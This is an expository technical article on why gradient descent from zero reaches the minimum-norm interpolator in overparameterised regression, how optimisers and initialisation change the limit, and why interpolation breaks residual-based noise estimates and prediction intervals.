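# Gradient descent on overparameterised regression: minimum-norm interpolation and its effect on calibration and uncertainty

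## What are overparameterised regression, interpolation, calibration and coverage?

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as a house price, from a list of measurements. A regression model has adjustable parameters, which a training algorithm sets using examples with known answers. A model with more parameters than training examples is overparameterised. It can usually reproduce every training answer exactly, including any random error in those answers, and a fitted model that does so is called an interpolator.

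Statisticians long advised against this. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) describes the traditional rule as choosing fewer parameters than examples. For larger models, the classical remedy was regularisation, a penalty or constraint that keeps the model from fitting noise and so leaves some training error. But several neural networks are flexible enough to fit pure noise, reach zero or almost zero training error, and still predict well on new data. Linear regression with more parameters than examples can behave the same way, and it is simple enough to analyse exactly. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) note in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, finds the interpolator with the smallest parameters when it starts from zero on this kind of regression.

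Much of the work on interpolators is about whether their predictions are close to the truth. Users often also need a reliable estimate of how far off a prediction might be. Calibration and coverage are the two standard ways to make that requirement precise.

### The linear model and its exact fits

A linear model turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into the prediction w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The weights w are the parameters. The entries of x need not be raw measurements. They can be powers of a measurement, or the outputs of many random functions of it, so d can be as large as the modeller likes. Stacking the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, and the n answers (the labels) in a vector y, gives the usual assumption about where the data come from:

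y = Xw\* + ε

Here w\* is the vector of true weights and ε is the vector of noise terms, which are independent across examples with mean zero and variance σ². The ratio γ = d/n measures how overparameterised the model is. When γ is above 1, there are more parameters than examples.

A loss is a function that measures how bad a prediction is, given the true label. The most common loss in regression is the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The average loss over the training examples is the training loss, and the expected loss on a new example is the risk, or population loss. The modeller wants a low risk but can compute only the training loss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) stress in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the model that minimises the training loss will not normally minimise the risk.

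The gradient of the training loss collects its slopes with respect to the d weights. A gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, downhill. If the training loss is half the mean squared error and η is the step size, the step is

w_new = w + (η/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw)

The vector y − Xw contains the residuals, the gaps between labels and predictions. When all the residuals are zero, the step is zero, so gradient descent stops at any exact fit it reaches.

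The row space of X contains every weighted sum of the training inputs. The null space contains every vector v with Xv = 0, which means v is at right angles to all the training inputs. Any weight vector splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part. Adding a null-space vector v to the weights w changes no training prediction, because X(w + v) = Xw. With n equations and d unknowns, the null space has at least d − n dimensions. If d is greater than n, it therefore contains infinitely many vectors, and adding any of them to an exact fit gives another exact fit.

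There does have to be a first one. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, use the condition that the n training inputs are linearly independent, which guarantees an exact fit for any labels whatever. (Two examples with identical inputs and different labels would violate it, since no function of the input can match both.) Under that condition exactly one of the exact fits lies in the row space:

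ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Every other exact fit is ŵ + v for some nonzero null-space vector v. Because ŵ and v are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖². So ŵ has the smallest Euclidean norm of all exact fits, and is called the minimum-norm interpolator. It is also called the ridgeless solution, because ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm of the weights, approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero.

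### One training point and two weights

The smallest useful case has n = 1 and d = 2. Take a single training input x = (1, 2) with label y = 5. An exact fit must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which is the equation of a line. The row space is the line through the origin and (1, 2), and the null space is the line through the origin and (2, −1), since 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0. The exact fits are therefore

w = (1, 2) + c(2, −1), for any number c

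with squared length 5 + 5c². The shortest has c = 0, which is (1, 2). The formula above agrees: XXᵀ is 1² + 2² = 5, so ŵ = (1, 2) × 5/5.

| c | Weights | Squared length | Prediction at (1, 2) | Prediction at (2, 4) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3) | 10 | 5 | 10 | −1 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | (7, −1) | 50 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

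All four fits have zero training loss. They agree at (2, 4), which lies in the row space, but disagree at (1, 0), where a suitable choice of c can give any prediction. The training data do not determine c, so it depends on the algorithm, and gradient descent started at zero converges to (1, 2).

### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

To express uncertainty, a model can output a quantile instead of a point prediction. The τ-quantile of the label at input x is the smallest number t such that the label is at most t with probability at least τ. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes the true 95% quantile as an ideal upper confidence bound for the label. In the linear model, the τ-quantile is w\*·x + z_τ, where z_τ is the τ-quantile of the noise.

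Suppose the true weights in the one-point example are (1, 1) and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ = 2. At the input (1, 2), the true mean is 3. The 90% quantile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the true 90% quantile of the label is about 5.56. The observed label of 5 is one standard deviation above the true mean, which is not unusual.

A prediction interval has a lower and an upper end, and should contain the new label with a chosen probability, called the nominal level. With the same numbers and a nominal level of 90%, the central interval at (1, 2) runs from about −0.29 to 6.29. Coverage is the actual probability that the new label falls below the predicted upper quantile, or inside the predicted interval. A method under-covers if its coverage is below the nominal level and over-covers if it is above. Bai and colleagues reasonably treat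 under-coverage as worse, because an upper bound that is too high is wasteful but usually tolerable, whereas labels exceed a bound that is too low more often than they should.

Coverage probability can be defined in two ways, because both the training set and the new example are random. Average coverage, which statisticians call marginal coverage, averages over both. Coverage conditional on the training set holds the training data and the fitted model fixed, and averages only over new examples. Average coverage is the mean of this conditional coverage over random draws of the training set, so an average of 90% does not guarantee 90% coverage for the one training set a user has. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe a worst case at a nominal level of 90%, in which one training set in ten could give intervals that never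 contain the new label while the other nine give intervals that always do, making average coverage exactly 90%.

Papers use these terms differently. Bai and colleagues use "marginal coverage" to mean the coverage of one fixed fitted function, which in the terms above is coverage conditional on the training set.

A third notion, test-conditional coverage, is the probability that the interval contains the label, given the new input. An interval method can cover 90% of the labels in a population overall while covering 100% in one half and 80% in the other. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) distinguishes test-conditional coverage from the other two notions. Of the three, it is closest to what an individual patient would ask about a medical prediction.

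### Calibration of class probabilities

Some models predict a category, and state their uncertainty as a probability. For a label Y that is either 0 or 1, let f(x) be the stated probability that Y = 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues call f perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value p that f outputs

If a model is calibrated, 20% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 20% should turn out positive. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. If a classifier outputs 95% for half of its cases and 5% for the rest, but the true frequencies are 80% and 20%, its expected calibration error is 0.15. This classifier is overconfident because its probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies.

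A calibrated model can still give poor estimates of the true probability at individual inputs. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

With more than two classes, calibration has more than one definition. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting stated probabilities after training, distinguishes top-class calibration, which checks only the probability of the highest-scoring class, from full calibration, which checks the whole list of probabilities. A model can have the first without the second. For example, when it gives its top class a probability of 70%, that class may be correct 70% of the time, but the model may divide the other 30% wrongly among the remaining classes.

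### Noise in the labels and uncertainty about the function

A prediction can miss because the label is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the fitted function is wrong (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be at fifty-fifty on both questions, but a dictionary can resolve only the second. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which one forecaster is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while another offers 20% as a best guess from very little data.

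In the linear model, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are clearly separate. The noise variance σ² is aleatoric, while uncertainty about w\* is epistemic and would vanish if one knew the true weights. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together in classifiers, says more generally that someone who knew the exact distribution of the label at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, however random the label remained. It adds that changing the problem can move the boundary, since measuring an extra feature may explain some of what had looked like noise.

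Outside such models, the terms are less settled. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, finds that some definitions equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among plausible models, and others with the number of plausible models that remain. A belief divided between two opposite models then scores high on the first definition and lower on the second. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contains contradictions and needs replacing. These disputes matter little for linear regression with a stated noise variance, where the distinction is hard to do without.

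The one-point example shows that epistemic uncertainty has two sources. One is the null space, because the exact fits disagree at (1, 0), where the data do not determine c. The other is the noise in the training label, which every exact fit reproduces. At (1, 2) every exact fit predicts 5, and if the true weights are (1, 1) they are all wrong by 2, so agreement among interpolators is not evidence that they are right.

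### The zero-residual problem

The standard way to learn the size of the noise is to look at the residuals. Fitting makes them smaller than the noise itself, but in the classical case, with fewer parameters than examples, the shrinkage is predictable. With n = 100 and d = 90 the noise terms have an expected sum of squares of 100σ², and the residuals after fitting have one of only 10σ². The textbook estimate corrects for this by dividing by n − d instead of n:

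σ̂² = ‖y − Xŵ‖² / (n − d)

The estimate is right on average when n is greater than d. Shen and colleagues point out that it becomes unusable once the model interpolates, because the numerator is zero whatever the noise. The divisor is also zero or negative. Rescaling can't fix the zero numerator, since any multiple of zero is zero.

Prediction intervals built from training residuals also fail for interpolators. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, describe a "naive" 90% interval, which extends on either side of the prediction by the 90% quantile of the absolute training residuals. They expect it to under-cover even for ordinary models, because overfitting makes training residuals smaller than errors on new data. An interpolator's training residuals are all zero, so the interval has zero width.

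An interpolator still makes errors on new data. Zhou and colleagues write the population loss of a linear predictor under squared loss as the noise variance σ² plus the excess error, which is the expected squared gap between the prediction and the true mean. These two terms correspond to the two kinds of uncertainty, and the interpolator's training loss of zero does not measure either of them.

Suppose the only training point has input (1, 2) and label 5. The label could have come from true weights (1, 2) and no noise, from (1, 1) and a noise term of 2, or from (0, 0) and a noise term of 5. The minimum-norm fit is (1, 2) with zero residual in all three cases, so the information about how much of the label is noise is lost.

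## Why does gradient descent from zero reach the minimum-norm solution?

Every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero never gain a component in the null space of the data matrix. Exactly one interpolator has no such component, and it is the one with the smallest norm.

### The proof for squared loss

For squared loss, a gradient step adds (η/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw) to the weights. The product Xᵀ(y − Xw) is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its residual, so it lies in the row space of X whatever the current weights are. The zero vector also lies in the row space, so weights that start there stay in the row space after every step. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) states this property as a lemma.

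The steps also have to lead to an exact fit. Write e_k = y − Xw_k for the residuals after k steps. Substituting the gradient step into this definition gives

e_{k+1} = (I − (η/n) XXᵀ) e_k

Let λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_n be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n, which are the squared singular values of X divided by n. All of them are positive when the training inputs are linearly independent. Along the i-th eigenvector, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλ_i. These factors all lie strictly between −1 and 1 exactly when

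0 < η < 2/λ₁

and in that case the residuals shrink to zero geometrically.

A vanishing training loss does not by itself imply that the weights settle down. As Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) point out in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, the null space gets in the way, because weights can drift along it without changing any training prediction. Iterates that start at zero cannot drift like this. Any w in the row space has the form Xᵀa, and so satisfies w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xw. Since Xw_k approaches y, the weights w_k approach

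ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Every other interpolator is ŵ plus a nonzero null-space vector, so it lies outside the row space and, by Pythagoras' theorem, is longer.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives this argument for step sizes up to 1/λ₁, half the range for which gradient descent converges. The paper also covers data that no weights fit exactly, where gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest weight vector that minimises the training loss.

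In the one-point example, with input (1, 2), label 5 and loss ½(y − xᵀw)², the only eigenvalue is 1² + 2² = 5, so the step size must be below 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) and reaches (0.5, 1). The next two reach (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and the weights converge to (1, 2), with the remaining distance halving at each step. At a step size of exactly 0.4, the weights would alternate between (0, 0) and (2, 4), and at 0.5 they would diverge.

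### Strong directions first

The same calculation describes the weights at every intermediate step. Let u_i be the eigenvector of XXᵀ/n that belongs to λ_i, with length 1, and let v_i be the matching unit vector in the row space, which is Xᵀu_i divided by its length. After k steps from zero,

w_k = Σ_i [1 − (1 − ηλ_i)ᵏ] · (u_i·y)/√(nλ_i) · v_i

The bracket is a filter that gives the fraction of the i-th component of the labels that the model has fitted so far. It starts at 0 and tends to 1. *Refresh or Realize?* (2026) derives an equivalent expression, written as a sum over the k steps, that holds even when XXᵀ has no inverse.

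The table shows this fraction for three directions at a step size of 0.5.

| λ_i | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |

Gradient descent fits strong directions, in which the training inputs vary a lot, almost at once, and weak ones last. The division by √(nλ_i) means that fitting a given label component takes a larger weight in a weaker direction. Noise has the same variance σ² along every u_i, so in the finished fit it adds variance σ²/(nλ_i) to the weight along v_i. That is a hundred times as much at λ_i = 0.01 as at λ_i = 1. The most amplified noise therefore enters the weights last, which is why stopping early can limit it.

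The length of the last part depends on the weakest direction. With a step size of 1/λ₁, reducing the weakest residual component to a fraction ε of its initial size takes at most about (λ₁/λ_n) ln(1/ε) steps. *Moment bounds for condition numbers and singular values* (2026) studies these step counts for random data. If X is large and its entries are independent standard normal numbers, then by random matrix theory the eigenvalues lie between (√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)². Reaching ε = 1% then takes about 40 steps at γ = 4 but about 8,000 at γ = 1.1, close to the interpolation threshold. In practice, a model with only slightly more parameters than examples may still be far from the theorem's limit when training ends.

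### Starting somewhere else

Nothing in the residual calculation required a start at zero. From any start w₀, the steps add only row-space vectors, so the null-space part of w₀ survives unchanged while the row-space part converges to ŵ. The limit is

w_∞ = ŵ + (I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X) w₀

The matrix in brackets keeps the null-space part of a vector and removes the rest. The limit is the interpolator nearest to w₀ in Euclidean distance, because w_∞ − w₀ lies in the row space and so is perpendicular to the set of interpolators. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove this nearest-point result in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, and allow the step size to change during training as long as it stays at or below 1/λ₁ and does not tend to zero.

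| Step | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (2, −1) | Residual in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | (2.75, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | (2.875, 0.75) | 0.625 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 0 |

The start (2, −1) is in the null space of the one-point problem, so it predicts 0 at the training input, just as (0, 0) does. The two runs have identical training losses at every step, but at (1, 0) the run from (0, 0) ends up predicting 1 and the run from (2, −1) ends up predicting 3.

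*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* notes that gradient descent can reach any interpolator from a suitable starting point. If the starting vector points in a uniformly random direction, training leaves an average fraction 1 − 1/γ of its squared length unchanged, where γ is the number of parameters per example. With ten parameters per example, that fraction is 90%. Two random starts therefore lead to different interpolators, and ensembles make use of the disagreement between them.

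Someone who wants the minimum-norm solution from a non-zero start can either project the start onto the row space before training or add a small ridge penalty to the loss. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that with the penalty, gradient descent converges from any start to a point whose distance from the minimum-norm solution is at most proportional to the penalty. However, a small penalty shrinks the null-space part slowly. Adding ½ × 0.01 × ‖w‖² to the one-point loss changes the fit to (0.998, 1.996), and each step of size 0.1 multiplies the null-space part by 0.999. That part takes almost 700 steps to halve, whereas the residual halves in about one.

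### Changes that keep the limit

The same proof shows that any method that starts at zero, changes the weights only by linear combinations of the training inputs, and converges to an exact fit must end at ŵ.

Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one example or a small random batch, meets these conditions because the gradient for a single example is a multiple of that example's input. With a constant step size, stochastic methods usually keep fluctuating around their target, because the gradients for different examples point in different directions even at the best fit. At an interpolator, every residual is zero, so every example's gradient is zero and the fluctuations die out. *On the Regularization Effect of Stochastic Gradient Descent applied to Least Squares* (2020) finds that, as in full-batch gradient descent, the error is expected to decay faster in directions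 with large singular values than in the others.

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. If there is no initial momentum, every step is a combination of past and current gradients, so the weights again stay in the row space. The filter view extends to such methods. *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces* (2019) writes gradient descent as a polynomial in XᵀX applied to Xᵀy, and different coefficients give a different route to the same end point. The conjugate gradient method is a classical solver for linear systems whose iterates come from the same family of polynomials, and it often converges much faster. It also reaches ŵ when started at zero.

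### Changes that select another interpolator

Mirror descent is a generalisation of gradient descent that takes its steps in transformed coordinates. The modeller chooses a strictly convex function ψ, called the potential, and updates its gradient in place of the weights:

∇ψ(w_new) = ∇ψ(w) − η ∇L(w)

where L is the training loss. Now ∇ψ(w) accumulates the multiples of the training inputs, and w itself may leave the row space. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, summarise the known result: if training starts where ψ is smallest, mirror descent and its stochastic version converge to the interpolator with the smallest value of ψ. With ψ = ½‖w‖² the update is ordinary gradient descent, and the result reduces to the theorem proved above.

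A simpler variation multiplies every gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix M, called a preconditioner. This is mirror descent with a quadratic potential, and from zero it reaches

MXᵀ(XMXᵀ)⁻¹y

which minimises wᵀM⁻¹w among the exact fits. Rescaling the features has the same effect. Suppose a modeller doubles the first feature of the one-point example, so that the input becomes (2, 2). The minimum-norm fit to the new input is (1.25, 1.25), which in the old units is (2.5, 1.25). Preconditioning with M = diag(4, 1) would give the same weights.

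Several of these fits to the single training point are easy to compute.

| What the fit minimises | Weights | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights (ℓ1 norm) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Largest absolute weight (ℓ∞ norm) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Euclidean length after doubling feature 1 | (2.5, 1.25) | 2.5 |

The units of the features affect the predictions of a minimum-norm interpolator, but not those of a linear model with fewer parameters than examples and a unique least-squares fit. If the first feature in the example were a length, and the modeller recorded it in centimetres instead of metres, the weights in the original units would be about (4.998, 0.001), and the second feature would have almost no effect on the predictions. The minimum-norm solution is therefore defined only once the scale of each input is fixed.

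Adaptive methods such as Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, rescale each coordinate during training according to the gradients seen so far, and the solution they converge to is harder to describe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a statement about an optimiser's implicit bias is incomplete unless it specifies the parameterisation and the normalisation conventions. It also notes that on some problems adaptive methods reach zero training error but have higher test error than stochastic gradient descent. It presents this as a warning rather than a general verdict.

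*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) calls a direct analysis of Adam's bias challenging, and studies sign descent as a stand-in. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. On the one-point problem, it moves from zero along (1, 1). If the step sizes shrink slowly enough, it converges to (1.67, 1.67), the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. With several training points, the signs can change during training, and the end point generally has no such simple formula.

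These choices can affect accuracy on real data. Varma and Hassibi recount experiments from 2019 with ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. Mirror descent with an ℓ10 potential gave better test accuracy than stochastic gradient descent, while an ℓ1 potential gave worse. In wider evaluations in 2022 and 2023, the ranking of potentials varied with the model and dataset.

### Preconditioning that depends on the gradient

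Many practical optimisers pass the gradient through a nonlinear function before using it. Ghane and colleagues study a broad class of them, which they call dual space preconditioned gradient descent:

w_new = w − η F(∇L(w))

Here F is the gradient of a convex function. This method transforms the loss gradient, unlike mirror descent, which transforms the weights. Ghane and colleagues prove that, for overparameterised linear models and suitable convex losses, including squared loss, the full-batch method converges at an exponential rate to an exact fit that depends on F.

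If F changes only the length of the gradient, each step is still a combination of training inputs and the limit is the same as for gradient descent. This is true of normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length (plus a small constant), and gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold. The theorem holds for both methods with any batch size and any starting point w₀, so they converge to the interpolator nearest to w₀. The theorem also covers models with several outputs, whose weights form a matrix. There, a smooth preconditioner that acts on the singular values of the full-batch gradient matrix also leaves the limit unchanged. The paper leaves the non-smooth case, which includes the optimiser Muon, to future work.

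If F treats the coordinates differently, the limit can depend on the step size. The paper proves this with a one-point problem that has input (1, 2), label 0 and start (1, 1). Its F adds two things together: the gradient itself, and a copy of the gradient with each entry moved towards zero by up to 1. The first gradient is (3, 6), which F turns into (3, 6) + (2, 5) = (5, 11). That is not a multiple of (1, 2), so the first step adds a null-space part. For step sizes between 5/54 and 7/54, the gradient after this step is so small that the copy is zero. The method is plain gradient descent from then on, and it preserves whatever null-space part it has. The limit is

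(0.4 + 0.4η, −0.2 − 0.2η)

Gradient descent from the same start ends at (0.4, −0.2) for every step size that converges. The preconditioned method ends at (0.44, −0.22) with η = 0.1 and at (0.448, −0.224) with η = 0.12.

The differences here are small, but they show that the limit can't be described as the minimiser of a fixed norm. Ghane and colleagues see the same dependence in simulations of a simplified Adam without momentum or weight decay. This method divides each gradient entry by its absolute value plus a constant, so it resembles sign descent when gradients are large and gradient descent when they are small. In one simulation with 100 examples and 200 features, changing the step size changed the end point, although the training loss still reached zero.

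The distance between the preconditioned limit and the gradient descent limit is at most a constant times the distance from the starting weights to the gradient descent limit. Fine-tuning from weights that already nearly fit the data should therefore give similar results with or without preconditioning. For a model trained with Adam from a distant start, the minimum-norm formula is at best an approximation, and the constant in the bound can be large.

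### Neural networks that stay near their starting point

A neural network's output f(x; θ) is not linear in its parameters θ. Near the starting parameters θ₀ it is approximately linear:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is a linear model in the change θ − θ₀. Its features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), and they can depend on x in a complicated way. The change starts at zero, so the theorem applies without modification. Gradient descent on the linearised model finds the smallest change of parameters that fits the data.

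To write the resulting function, let Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), which researchers call the neural tangent kernel, and write f₀ for the initial function. The limit is

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here Θ(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, Θ(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and f₀(X) lists the initial predictions. The trained network is its initial function plus a minimum-norm correction for that function's errors on the training set. The formula returns y exactly at the training inputs, but elsewhere part of f₀ remains, just as the null-space part of w₀ remains in the linear model. Hastie and colleagues assume that f₀ is close to zero, which removes this part. The filter that fits strong directions first also applies here, with the eigenvalues of Θ(X, X)/n in place of λ_i.

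Whether the formula holds for a real network depends on how far the network's parameters move. In a very wide network with suitable scaling, each parameter needs to change only slightly for the output to change a lot. Hastie and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Chizat and Bach that depends more on scale than on width. If the initial output is close to zero and the modeller multiplies the network's output by a large number c, the parameters have to move only about 1/c as far to fit the labels. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of that movement, so after multiplication by c it is of order c × (1/c)², or 1/c, and vanishes as c grows. Theorists call this regime lazy training.

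Even infinitely wide networks can leave the linear (lazy) regime, and researchers have studied some that do. Such a network learns its features and its regression function together, whereas the formula assumes the features are fixed from the start. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolator behaves.

### Diagonal linear networks

The effect of leaving the lazy regime is easiest to see in a model that theorists designed for the purpose. A diagonal linear network predicts w·x like any linear model, but trains other parameters u and v, with

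w_i = u_iᴰ − v_iᴰ

When the depth D is 1, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest to the start in Euclidean distance, as before. When D is 2 or more, the result also depends on the size of the starting parameters. Suppose every u_i and v_i starts at s^(1/D), where s is the initialisation scale. The weights w then start at zero whatever s is, so a linear model would always reach the same solution.

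For depth 2 a short calculation explains why the network does not. Let g_i be the slope of the training loss with respect to w_i, and take infinitely small steps, a limit known as gradient flow. Then u_i changes at rate −2u_i g_i and v_i at rate +2v_i g_i, so the product u_i v_i never changes and stays equal to s. It follows that w_i moves at rate

−4 √(w_i² + 4s²) · g_i

If s is large compared with the weights, the square root is nearly the same for all of them, and the model follows ordinary gradient descent. If s is small, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its size. Weights that become larger early on then grow faster than the rest, so the final fit tends to be sparse, with most weights near zero.

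The end point is the interpolator that minimises the potential

Σ_i [ w_i arsinh(w_i/2s) − √(w_i² + 4s²) ]

where arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. This behaves like the squared ℓ2 norm for large s and favours a small ℓ1 norm as s shrinks. Minimising it over the exact fits to the one-point example gives the following values.

| Initialisation scale s | Final weights | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
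| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.46, 2.27) | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 0.0001 | (0.016, 2.49) | 0.016 |

As s shrinks, the weights move from the minimum-ℓ2 fit (1, 2) towards the minimum-ℓ1 fit (0, 2.5). At the bottom of the table, reducing s a hundredfold reduces the distance to the minimum-ℓ1 fit only tenfold. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for this rate when the minimum-ℓ1 fit is unique. At depth 2 the distance shrinks like s^(1−ϱ), where ϱ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the training data. In the one-point example ϱ equals ½, which gives the square-root rate in the table. At depth 3 or more, the distance is proportional to s.

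The difference between depths is largest when the labels contain noise. In Matt and Stöger's noisy simulations, ϱ was very close to 1. At ϱ = 0.9, s would have to be ten billion times smaller to reduce the distance tenfold, which is impractical. Two-layer diagonal networks trained on noisy data may therefore end up far from the ℓ1 solution in the limit theorem, while deeper ones get closer.

Actual training takes finite steps, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the analysis to gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent at any depth of 2 or more. The end point still minimises a function of the same type, but for a slightly different initialisation. For gradient descent on the simpler model w_i = u_iᴰ, they show that this shift in initialisation grows at most in proportion to the largest step size. When the starting value differs between coordinates, they relate the limit to a weighted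 ℓ1 norm, and *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) likewise obtains a modified ℓ1 norm for infinitely small starts.

Between the two extremes, *Closed-form ℓᵣ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) assigns each initialisation scale an effective exponent p between 1 and 2, and treats the trained network as if it were the interpolator with the smallest ℓp norm. In the paper's experiments, the norms of trained networks grew or levelled off with the number of examples as this approximation predicts.

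The choice of norm can determine whether an interpolator is useful. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) consider noiseless labels, a sparse true weight vector and far more features than examples. They construct a family of norms that mix ℓ1 and ℓ∞, with one adjustable constant. The training error vanishes on both sides of a threshold, but the minimum-norm interpolator recovers the true weights in the limit on only one side and does no better than setting every weight to zero on the other.

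They also trained transformers on modular arithmetic, and smaller output scales led to larger late improvements on unseen examples. This agrees only qualitatively with the diagonal-network analysis, and nobody has derived the norm that a transformer minimises, if there is one.

### Where the account stops

The theorem describes the limit of training and requires a linear or nearly linear model whose residuals go to zero. Diagonal networks relax the requirement of linearity in the parameters, but their predictions are still linear in the input. Hastie and colleagues called the bias of gradient methods on fully nonlinear models a broadly open problem, and the results on diagonal networks do not solve it.

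Common training choices break the other condition. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, often drives the solution away from interpolation, as Ghane and colleagues note when they exclude it from their analysis. Losses other than squared error may not be minimised by an exact fit, or training on them may reach one by a different path.

Large language models are often trained on most of their text only about once. Such a model may have enough parameters to memorise a great deal, but a single pass is unlikely to drive every residual to zero. In the one-point example, one pass is a single step that ends at (0.5, 1), where the model predicts 2.5 for a label of 5. If a linear model starts at zero, its weights are still in the row space after one pass, so they have no null-space part, but they are not the minimum-norm interpolator.

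Training in a single pass also avoids part of the zero-residual problem. If the examples are independent draws, the residual on each one just before the model trains on it is a prediction error on new data. The average of these squared errors estimates the noise variance plus the model's excess error at that stage of training. An interpolator's final residuals cannot provide this estimate because they are all zero.

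## How does the choice of loss change the solution?

The proof for squared loss relied on each gradient being a combination of the training inputs and on the training loss reaching zero only at an exact fit. Any other loss with both properties leads to the same interpolator if training converges.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, classify losses by whether a finite prediction minimises them. The usual regression losses are smallest only when the prediction equals the label. The logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, keeps falling towards zero as the prediction moves further to the correct side, but never reaches it.

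### Losses that are smallest at zero residual

Let r = y − w·x be the residual on one example. For τ strictly between 0 and 1, each of these losses is zero at r = 0 and positive elsewhere.

| Loss | Value at residual r |
|---|---|
| Squared | r²/2 |
| Absolute | \|r\| |
| Huber, with threshold δ | r²/2 if \|r\| ≤ δ, otherwise δ\|r\| − δ²/2 |
| Pinball, at level τ | τr if r > 0, otherwise (1 − τ)\|r\| |
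| Expectile, at level τ | τr² if r > 0, otherwise (1 − τ)r² |

Pinball loss is the standard loss for learning quantiles. At τ = 0.9, predicting one unit too low gives nine times the loss of predicting one unit too high. Expectile loss applies the same asymmetry to squared errors.

For any loss ℓ in the table, the gradient of the training loss is −(1/n) Σ_i ℓ′(r_i) x_i, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. Changing the loss changes only the multipliers ℓ′(r_i), so weights that start at zero stay in the row space. If the training loss tends to zero, the weights converge to the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ, as they do for squared loss.

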